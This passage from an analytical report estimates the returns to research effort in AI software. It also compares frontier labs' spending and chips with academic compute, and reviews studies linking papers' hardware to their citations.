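If φ is below 1, the middle term shrinks as A rises, so the same effort brings less progress. To hold g steady, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles, where r, the returns, equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). For each doubling of efficiency, effort therefore has to double if returns are 1, rise about 1.4-fold if they are 2, and quadruple if they are 0.5.

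High returns therefore don't reduce the amount of research each discovery takes. Even with returns of 5, each doubling of the transistor count took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. The amount needed falls only if φ is above 1, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Returns of 1 also matter to forecasters as the threshold for accelerating progress if AI systems do the research. Doubling efficiency would let the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. With returns above 1, those researchers would more than double efficiency again, while with returns below 1, each round of gains would be smaller than the last.

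### Estimates from counts of papers

In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research effort in AI software. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they took existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved and used the number of papers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. If, hypothetically, the number of papers grew by half each year while efficiency doubled, returns would be ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 1.7.

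The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But the ranges around them were very wide, overlapped heavily, and together included values both below and above 1.

One advantage of counting papers instead of researchers is that productive researchers publish more and so count for more. But a paper count leaves out people who train models and publish little. It is also a poor measure when ideas move between fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, an idea from computer vision that lets each layer of a network add to its input instead of replacing it. A count of language papers misses that work, while a count that added all of computer vision would include many papers with no bearing on language models.

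### An estimate from OpenAI's spending

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort directly, using OpenAI's compute spending and headcount from 2022 to 2025. If efficiency improves at a constant rate, returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They expressed annual growth in natural logarithms: 1.3 for OpenAI's compute spending (3.7-fold), 0.85 for its staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for the efficiency of language models (threefold).

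Combining chips and staff into one figure for effort requires a weight for each. A company that spends sensibly moves money between the two until an extra dollar does equal good in either, so each input's share of the budget indicates how much it contributes. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute took 59 to 75 per cent of research spending, and used 67. The company accounts fit this guess. Anthropic's $1.90 of development compute for each dollar of staff cost makes compute 66 per cent of the total, and MiniMax's $3.00 makes it 75. The result is

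returns = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

On this estimate, OpenAI had to increase its research effort slightly faster than efficiency improved.

The choice of weights hardly changes the estimated returns, which are 0.93 at one end of the guessed range and 0.99 at the other. Measuring compute in dollars may matter more. If performance per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year, as Barnett found, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.8-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, and the estimated returns fall to 0.83.

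Accounting for spillovers from academic research would push the estimate the other way. OpenAI built on that research, and universities probably added staff and chips more slowly than OpenAI did, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill couldn't make this correction because they had no good record of academic compute. They note that the correction might be small, because academic methods may be less useful to labs if nobody has shown that they work at frontier scale.

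The 0.96 figure applies when chips and staff both keep growing. With compute fixed, only the third of effort that comes from labour can grow, so returns fall to 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. If a discovery doubles efficiency and with it the number of AI researchers, the added researchers find another 0.32 of a doubling, the researchers added by that gain find 0.32 of 0.32, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.5 doublings, so the original twofold gain grows to about 2.8-fold and stops. Ho and Whitfill found that the same correction also brings their paper-based estimates below 1. The correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between chips and researchers, and the gains would fade sooner if the two were complements.

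All of this depends on the figure of 1.1 for the growth rate of efficiency. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, a growth rate of 2.3 in natural logarithms, with an 80 per cent chance that the true improvement is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns if compute and staff both grow | Returns if compute is fixed |
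|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 33-fold | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Moving from threefold to tenfold doubles the returns, from just below 1 to well above it. With compute fixed, efficiency would have to improve about 33-fold a year for AI research to sustain itself, which is near the top of Ho's range.

### The dispute over the rate of progress

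The threefold figure is close to the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024. Other estimates, including margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

One common approach is to pick a level of performance, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. Few models qualify for any one level, so a single unusual model can distort the result. One such calculation gave a 30,000-fold drop a year. The 2024 study avoided this problem by fitting one formula for compute, performance and date to many models at once. But it assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Whitfill argues that true growth could be up to nine times slower. That would reduce a threefold yearly gain to growth of about 13 per cent a year, and returns to about 0.11.

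Comparisons between individual models suggest a rate in the middle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses. Training models to do well on benchmarks also makes progress look faster than it is.

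The calculation for OpenAI also assumed a constant rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model five submissions and no outside tools. If efficiency was accelerating too, dividing one growth rate by the other understates the returns, because some of the extra effort went into raising the pace. But developers also began using more compute to run their models at about the same time, so abilities could have improved faster without faster gains in training efficiency.

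Scale-dependent methods create the opposite error, making the returns to research look too high. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study implied a 2.23-fold gain a year at the frontier. Someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, about a third of the frontier rate on a log scale. The rest of the frontier gain came from larger training runs, which research effort alone could not have supplied. If OpenAI's progress split the same way, its returns at a fixed training-run size would be about 0.3 instead of 0.96.

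A contest with a fixed target, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, would avoid much of this dispute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1 per cent gain in the speedrun cost about $2,500 in human labour, but one figure for the whole contest can't show whether later gains cost more than early ones.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, records the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on a part of OpenAI's own code that the models never train on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 per cent. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40 per cent. A later model, at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

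Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown, since each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. METR, where both work, has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

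Some of the break could be an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI concedes the test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper.

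A fall in loss also has to be converted into a gain in efficiency, which requires knowing the floor, the level below which the loss can't go, and OpenAI doesn't know it. Suppose the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.1, close to the slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers. With an unchanged recipe, going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 6 times as much compute if the floor is zero and about 95 times as much if it is 0.5. To isolate the contribution of better methods, one would also have to subtract the growth in actual training compute, which OpenAI did not include in its record.

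### How much of the fall spending could explain

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. The company knows more about the causes than outsiders do, but we can't tell from its explanation whether discoveries became cheaper.

Without a figure for OpenAI's research spending in 2026, we can only estimate it from earlier trends. If spending kept growing 3.7-fold a year, it was about eight times as high in 2026 as the average for 2023 to 2025. Loss fell about seven times as fast, so each dollar bought slightly less reduction in loss than before. But OpenAI's development compute was projected to rise only 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If spending grew at that rate throughout, it was about three times the earlier average in 2026, and each dollar bought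 roughly two and a half times as much reduction in loss.

The timing of spending also makes the comparison harder. If the gains of 2026 came from long-term investment, as OpenAI says, some of the money was spent in earlier years, when loss hardly changed. Dividing each year's progress by that year's spending would then make discovery look too cheap in 2026 and too expensive in 2024.

As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 with a loss not much lower, and most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and warned that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly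 the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scored only 137.

The sevenfold figure therefore exaggerates how much overall AI progress has sped up, because it compares 2026 with years in which OpenAI's gains came mostly from elsewhere. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that getting better at this raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before.

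Anthropic's recent gains came with a much larger research bill, but larger final training runs don't seem to explain them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 a chip-hour, such a run costs at most about $187 million. Anthropic spent enough on development compute in the first half of 2026 to pay for more than 30 such runs. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, that was almost five times what it spent a year earlier.

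The start-up Magic describes an even wider gap between training and research costs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly $0.5 million of compute. A company without 100,000 chips could still find very large gains in 2026, so improvements are not close to running out. But the $0.5 million covers one run with a finished recipe, and Magic says of the earlier research only that it had been accumulating improvements for "a while".

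### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on progress per unit of effort comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check how METR reached its conclusion about diminishing returns.

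In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that if progress has sped up, the cause must be more research effort or higher returns to that effort. Davidson mostly credits effort, because AI systems have sharply increased the amount of useful labour while the growth of compute has not accelerated. But progress also became easier in some areas, such as reinforcement learning, so Davidson raises the estimate of returns slightly. Someone who doubts that AI has increased labour so much should raise it further.

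A rough calculation shows how much of the speed-up might be due to more productive labour. Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort, and chips and researchers substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would then raise effort by 4^0.33, or about 1.6-fold. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about eight times as much labour, so the missing factor of 1.3 would have to come from easier discoveries or from a larger role for labour than the budget shares imply. The fourfold figure is probably too high, though. If productivity only doubled, effort rose 1.26-fold and the unexplained factor grows to 1.6. But METR's range for the speed-up begins at 1.3, and at that low end a doubling of labour productivity would explain nearly all of it, so discovery need not have become any easier.

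## Who pays for the research and who has the chips

The largest developers can now spend far more than anyone else on finding new training methods, whether or not each method costs more to find than the last. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026, in its court battle with Elon Musk, that it expected to spend $50 billion that year. That would be average growth of 2.3-fold a year for nine years.

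Anthropic started later than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster, fourfold a year against threefold. Its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's filing is consistent with the quarterly figure. Financial Express reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

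These totals include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research and development, which covers staff as well as chips, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. It was $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). The published compute behind the median 2024 method in Barnett's catalogue cost $230,000, which OpenAI spends about every three and a half minutes at that rate.

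### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Google and Meta do not report their AI labs' spending separately, so hardware is a better basis for comparing the five largest Western developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates their hardware in December 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
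| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity the company had disclosed. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 leads to a similar estimate. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how many of their chips go to the AI labs and how many run advertising systems or serve cloud customers.

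The five together used chips equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that the equivalent of about 16 million were running worldwide, so the five had 38 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open models, recommendation systems and fields such as biology and robotics. The leaders' share is probably rising, because Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's about threefold. OpenAI would end the year with the equivalent of roughly 7 million H100s.

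OpenAI and Anthropic own very few AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents a whole data centre and part of another from a rival, Musk's SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Customers, investors and lenders

At Anthropic, customers now pay for most of the research. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving customers, paying partners and marketing. On revenue of $16.29 billion, that left about $10.8 billion, well above the estimated $5.93 billion spent on development compute. But in the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed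 the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and also cited $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

OpenAI relies more on investors. Its revenue in the first quarter was $5.7 billion, and it spent $3.5 billion of that on serving users. The remaining $2.2 billion covered about a quarter of its research and development. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI forecast early in the year that it would use up $25 billion of cash in 2026, and by December had raised that estimate to $45 billion.

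Both companies have also promised to buy far more computing than they use today. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895.4 billion, which is more than 22 years of spending at its third-quarter rate, but the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists end by 2036. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had committed to pay cloud companies an estimated $665 billion by 2030. Neither company can meet these obligations unless its revenue or fundraising keeps growing quickly.

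Lenders share the risk. In its study of how Anthropic finances its data centres, Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of disclosed debt behind their construction, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. If investors or lenders lost confidence, research budgets could fall much faster than they rose, because experiments are easier to cut than service to paying customers.

### The smaller Chinese developers

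MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, 2.4 times as much as a year earlier. MiniMax (2026) attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan (about $310 million), 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development, so investors are paying. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June, enough for about two more years at its recent rate of loss.

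MiniMax and Z.ai are falling further behind Anthropic in spending. Anthropic's development compute was about 3.5 times their combined research and development spending in the first half of 2025, and nearly ten times a year later. The true gap is wider, because the Chinese companies' figures include researchers' pay and Anthropic's does not.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. This leaves them less money for research, although Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on their other businesses. American export controls also limit which chips the Chinese companies can buy. Z.ai said it had tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost model released in August, entirely on Chinese-made chips.

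MiniMax and Z.ai are small only by American standards. MiniMax's research and development budget for half a year is more than a thousand times the cost of the compute reported for the median 2024 method. Both companies have enough money to try new ideas, though they could afford far fewer trials near the size of the largest models.

### What a university group has

The standard description of academic hardware, which dates from April 2024, is a survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions reported in *$100K or 100 Days*. They typically had between one and eight chips for days at a time. A tenth had access to H100s, then the newest generation. Several complained of queues, and one reported waits of up to two or three days. 41 per cent said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Only 17 per cent used their chips for pretraining experiments, all on models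 with fewer than a billion parameters.

About 85 per cent had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Buying chips was much cheaper than renting them for anyone who would keep a machine busy. A university could buy a machine with eight A100 chips for less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Newer figures suggest slow growth. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing, found that the share of papers reporting a single chip had declined, while set-ups of 3 to 16 chips had become more common. Papers reporting more than 32 remained rare. The most commonly reported chip in 2025 was the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. (These are incomplete data, since even at the conference with the best reporting only 42 per cent of papers gave both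 the type and number of chips.)

Australian universities had an average of 355 chips per 1,000 active users of their research computing systems, or about one chip for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). One person can use four chips at once only because most of the other users are not running anything at the time.

Four A100s have about the same rated speed as 1.2 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would take 37 days to repeat the published experiments behind the median method in Barnett's whole catalogue, and about ten years for the median method from 2024. A typical academic could therefore have found many of the older methods, but would need other people's chips to repeat the experiments behind most of the recent ones.

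Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 amounted to about 225 H100s for each of the 5,300 people it employed nine months later. Many of those people do no research, and many of the chips serve customers. Even if only a tenth of them were available for experiments, the average employee would have had 18 times as much hardware as the typical academic.

Access to chips varies greatly among universities. One respondent to the 2024 survey expected 10,000 H100s to serve all Swiss universities. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop chips in a single computer.

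### Grants and public machines

American universities depend heavily on the National Science Foundation. Its total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but it made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals that succeeded fell from 26 to 19 per cent, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Researchers now need to write more than five proposals on average to win a grant, up from about four, and they aren't paid for the time they spend on rejected ones.

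A growing share of research money goes to the richest departments. Between 2024 and 2025, annual research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

The median research university in a state that receives special federal help to compete for grants spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. The median 2024 method cost an estimated $670,000, including unpublished runs but not salaries. One such project would use 11 per cent of a year's computing research budget at the poorer university and 4.5 per cent at the richer one.

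Public computing centres can lend researchers more chips than their own universities have. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre in San Diego that will run the permanent version. Even if all that money paid for chips and the centre served only as many teams as the pilot, each team would get about $39,000, a sixth of the cost of the published compute behind the median 2024 method. The older national programme, ACCESS, offers both small allocations that are approved quickly and larger ones that researchers compete for, but its funding award ends in 2027.

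From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71 per cent of the users of the country's public computers and used about three quarters of the computing time.

Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI factories also let researchers apply for time on publicly funded machines. What researchers can do with that time depends heavily on how a government divides the chips. The Swiss project's 10,000 chips, working together, could repeat the experiments behind the median 2024 method in about 11 hours, while a researcher with ten of them would need 15 months. Giving every researcher a few chips will support many papers, but probably few tests large enough to persuade a company to adopt a method.

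### Donations and start-ups

Companies also give universities cloud credits, which are free time on chips the companies normally rent out. A gift of $20,000 would buy about 5,100 chip-hours at the median advertised price of November 2026, enough to run four H100s for 53 days. That is useful for a single paper but does not replace a machine that a group can use every day. Hao and colleagues found that, among papers on large models that name their funders, 85 per cent list a government, 29 per cent a company and 10 per cent a foundation.

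Donors have paid for larger projects when they set up their own institutions. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI. Its Olmo 3 models used about $16.7 million of compute, which is more than the median American research university spends on all its computing research in a year, even when universities in the poorer states are excluded.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of the training data. But it scored 78.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME competition, the lowest in a comparison where the other models scored between 91 and 96.

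Some investors pay for the search for new methods directly. Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, about as much as OpenAI spent on research and development in a month of early 2026. If SSI divided the money equally among the 50 ideas that Patel asked about, each would get $60 million, over ten times the cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. Few university projects could get $600,000. A start-up like this can test a method near full size without first building a large business, but its investors need it to profit from what it finds, which gives it a reason not to publish.

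### Where adopted methods come from

Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, up from nearly 90 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. These figures are weak evidence of who discovers methods, because a company can build a notable model with methods invented at universities that have never trained one.

Barnett's catalogue is more direct evidence. Academic groups developed seven of its 36 methods, or 19 per cent. Without the five from DeepSeek, whose model helped to define the list, the academic share rises to 23 per cent. That is much larger than universities' share of notable models.

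Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that academic-only teams were becoming less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large general-purpose models. They also reported that academics were turning to open models that companies had already trained.

Since then, academics have published a great deal on large models. Papers on these models rose from 2 per cent of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, 4,851 came from universities and 1,425 from companies. But few of the papers concerned pretraining, and nearly half were about running finished models, which fits the earlier finding that academics were moving toward work on other people's models. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author, so a professor's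 paper with several co-authors from Google counts as academic.

### When labs stop publishing

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mainly because the leading labs stopped reporting theirs. Outside estimates of training compute kept rising over the same period.

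Secrecy makes discovery more expensive for the field. Suppose a lab spends an average of $2.5 million to find one method that works, including the cost of ideas that fail. If five labs each find the same method in secret, they spend $12.5 million in total. If the first lab published the method, the other four could each test it for $160,000, roughly what DeepSeek's trials of fill-in-the-middle training cost, and the total would be about $3.1 million. But the inventor saves nothing by publishing and loses its lead, so each lab has a reason to keep its methods secret, even though all five would be better off if everyone published.

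Universities lose more than the labs do when the labs don't publish their methods. A lab can learn a rival's methods by hiring its staff or studying its models, but a doctoral student can't easily tell whether a frontier lab has already solved the same problem, or tried the idea and abandoned it.

Public knowledge of new methods therefore depends on developers who still publish, and some of them change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first, according to Epoch AI. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek released R1. Barnett could build the catalogue only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their recipes in detail.

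### Concentration or a division of labour

This evidence may mean that discovery is concentrating in a few companies. They have nearly all the hardware needed for large tests, and developing a typical new method now takes more compute than a university group owns. They can also outbid universities for researchers. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and universities can rarely match even DeepSeek's pay. If the trend continues, academics will mostly study and adapt models that companies have built.

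The other interpretation is that universities still supply ideas and companies scale them up. For example, an academic group developed FlashAttention, and Meta later used it in Llama 3. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. On this view, a university doesn't need to own 100,000 chips.

However, FlashAttention appeared in 2022, and the division-of-labour account needs more recent examples. Muon is a good one because it began in a contest, run on eight H100s, that a well-equipped university group could have entered. Gated DeltaNet is weaker support because it came from Nvidia. Neither example shows how often universities supply such methods.

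It would help to count the methods used in recent open models and sort them by whether any of the original authors worked for a company. The count would still leave out closed labs, which could bias it in either direction. It would miss methods that OpenAI invented and kept secret, making universities look more important than they are. It would also miss OpenAI's undisclosed use of academic methods, which even the inventors might not know about, and this would have the opposite effect.

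## Whether papers that used more compute have more influence

Nobody has traced the origin of every method in recent models, but citations are easy to count. Two large studies have compared papers' citation counts with the chips that researchers reported using. Papers that used more hardware get slightly more citations, but most highly cited papers came from groups with ordinary amounts of hardware. This is some evidence that modest resources suffice, though it is weaker evidence about training methods than about AI papers in general.

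### Papers on large models

Hao and colleagues searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 for terms such as "large language model". They found 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the chips, the senior author's employer and the funders from each paper. The citation counts came from Google Scholar and run up to March 2025.

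A survey asked 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 and the standard deviation was 933, so either a few papers used thousands of GPUs or the software misread their GPU counts.

Hao and colleagues measured hardware both by the number of GPUs and by their combined speed, which gives faster chips more weight. Citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with combined speed. But some highly cited papers came from institutions with little hardware.

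These correlations don't adjust for a paper's age, its topic or its authors' standing. A paper presented in December 2024 had three months to collect citations, while one from May 2022 had almost three years. Newer papers also tend to use faster chips, so mixing years probably hides part of any link between speed and citations. Mixing famous institutions with obscure ones probably exaggerates the link.

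The study has less evidence about acceptance. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR publishes its rejected papers, and the sample contains about 600 rejected or withdrawn ones. On average, these had fewer GPUs, less computing speed and smaller teams than the accepted papers, but the two groups looked very similar. This comparison does not fully support the study's conclusion that more GPU power makes publication at a leading conference more likely.

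The funding figures also cover only the 998 papers, about 15 per cent of the total, that gave a type of funder. Of these, 85 per cent listed a government. Researchers whose employer pays for everything have little reason to thank a funder, so the large government share mostly describes researchers who depend on grants. Hao and colleagues found no consistent link between a country's income per head and its number of funded papers.

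### Papers on language processing

The second study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, controls for more factors than the first. Shuai Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, between 2020 and 2025. They too used a language model to extract chip information from the papers, and checked its results against 400 papers they had read themselves.

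For each paper, Chen and colleagues took the largest set-up described and multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, without counting how long they ran. Eight A100s come to about 2,500 trillion operations per second. The median across papers rose from 91 trillion in 2020 to 1,248 trillion, or four A100s, in 2025.

The comparison of hardware with citations covers only papers from 2020 to 2023, which had had time to be cited. In each of those years, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the reported hardware capability, 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards. Of these papers, 14.5 per cent were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1 per cent of the rest. About seven in ten of the papers in that tenth therefore came from the four fifths with less hardware.

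Part of that difference could come from the papers' topics. Papers on AI agents and on models that write code report far more hardware than papers on syntax, and they may attract more citations for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and topic. They then used a regression to estimate how that ranking changes with hardware, holding constant the conference, year, topic (one of 29), team size and number of organisations involved.

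Among the 2,194 papers that reported both the model and the number of their chips, ten times the hardware was associated with a ranking 3.52 percentile points higher within a paper's group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). If the same slope held that far, a hundred times the hardware would be associated with a rise of about 7 points.

Hardware was also a poor predictor of any one paper's ranking. Adding it to the regression raised the explained share of variation by only 0.42 percentage points. The increase was small partly because the papers had fairly similar hardware. The slope and this increase together imply that, after the adjustments, a paper's hardware typically differed from the expected level by a factor of about 3.4. If it had typically differed a hundredfold, the same slope would still have explained only about 6 per cent of the variation.

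The result also depends on how citations are measured. With the percentile from OpenAlex, an open database of research that defines fields differently, the estimate falls from 3.52 points to 1.26, and the interval includes zero. With raw citation counts, ten times the hardware is associated with 61 per cent more citations. The figure is about 19 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few papers with very high counts.

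The gap between 61 and 19 per cent suggests that hardware matters more at the very top, where breakthroughs would be. Papers in the top fifth by hardware were also 1.59 times as likely as the rest to be among the most-cited 10 per cent, but 2.14 times as likely to be among the most-cited 5 per cent. An average over thousands of ordinary papers may therefore understate how much compute the rare important ones used.

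Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on papers in Findings, the conferences' secondary track. Papers there that used ten times the hardware ranked 4.6 percentile points higher on average, and the difference from the main programme's result could easily be due to chance.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found a positive but modest link between compute and influence, as well as influential papers by groups with few chips. The studies don't independently confirm each other, because all three conferences in Chen's study are among the eight in Hao's and the years overlap.

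The two studies differ on which feature of the hardware matters. Hao and colleagues found that the chips' combined speed tracked citations better than the number of chips did. In Chen and colleagues' regression, which included both the number of chips and their generation, ten times as many chips was associated with an increase of 4.57 percentile points, and using Nvidia's Ampere generation (which includes the A100) or newer with an increase of 4.16. The number of chips was the more reliable predictor across different measures of influence. Ten times as many chips was also associated with about 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, while newer chips showed no clear association. The award estimate is rough because only 111 of the 5,357 papers in that comparison, which ran to 2025, won one.

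The lack of controls in Hao's study probably explains much of the disagreement. Rich, well-known institutions buy new chips first, so papers that used faster chips also tend to have more famous authors, and a comparison without controls can't separate the two effects.

CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, required everyone who submitted a paper to its 2026 meeting to fill in a form about their hardware. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's newsletter, reports that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs, but gives no figures. The attendee thinks this is because a team with more GPUs can run more experiments, and so has more chances to find something that works.

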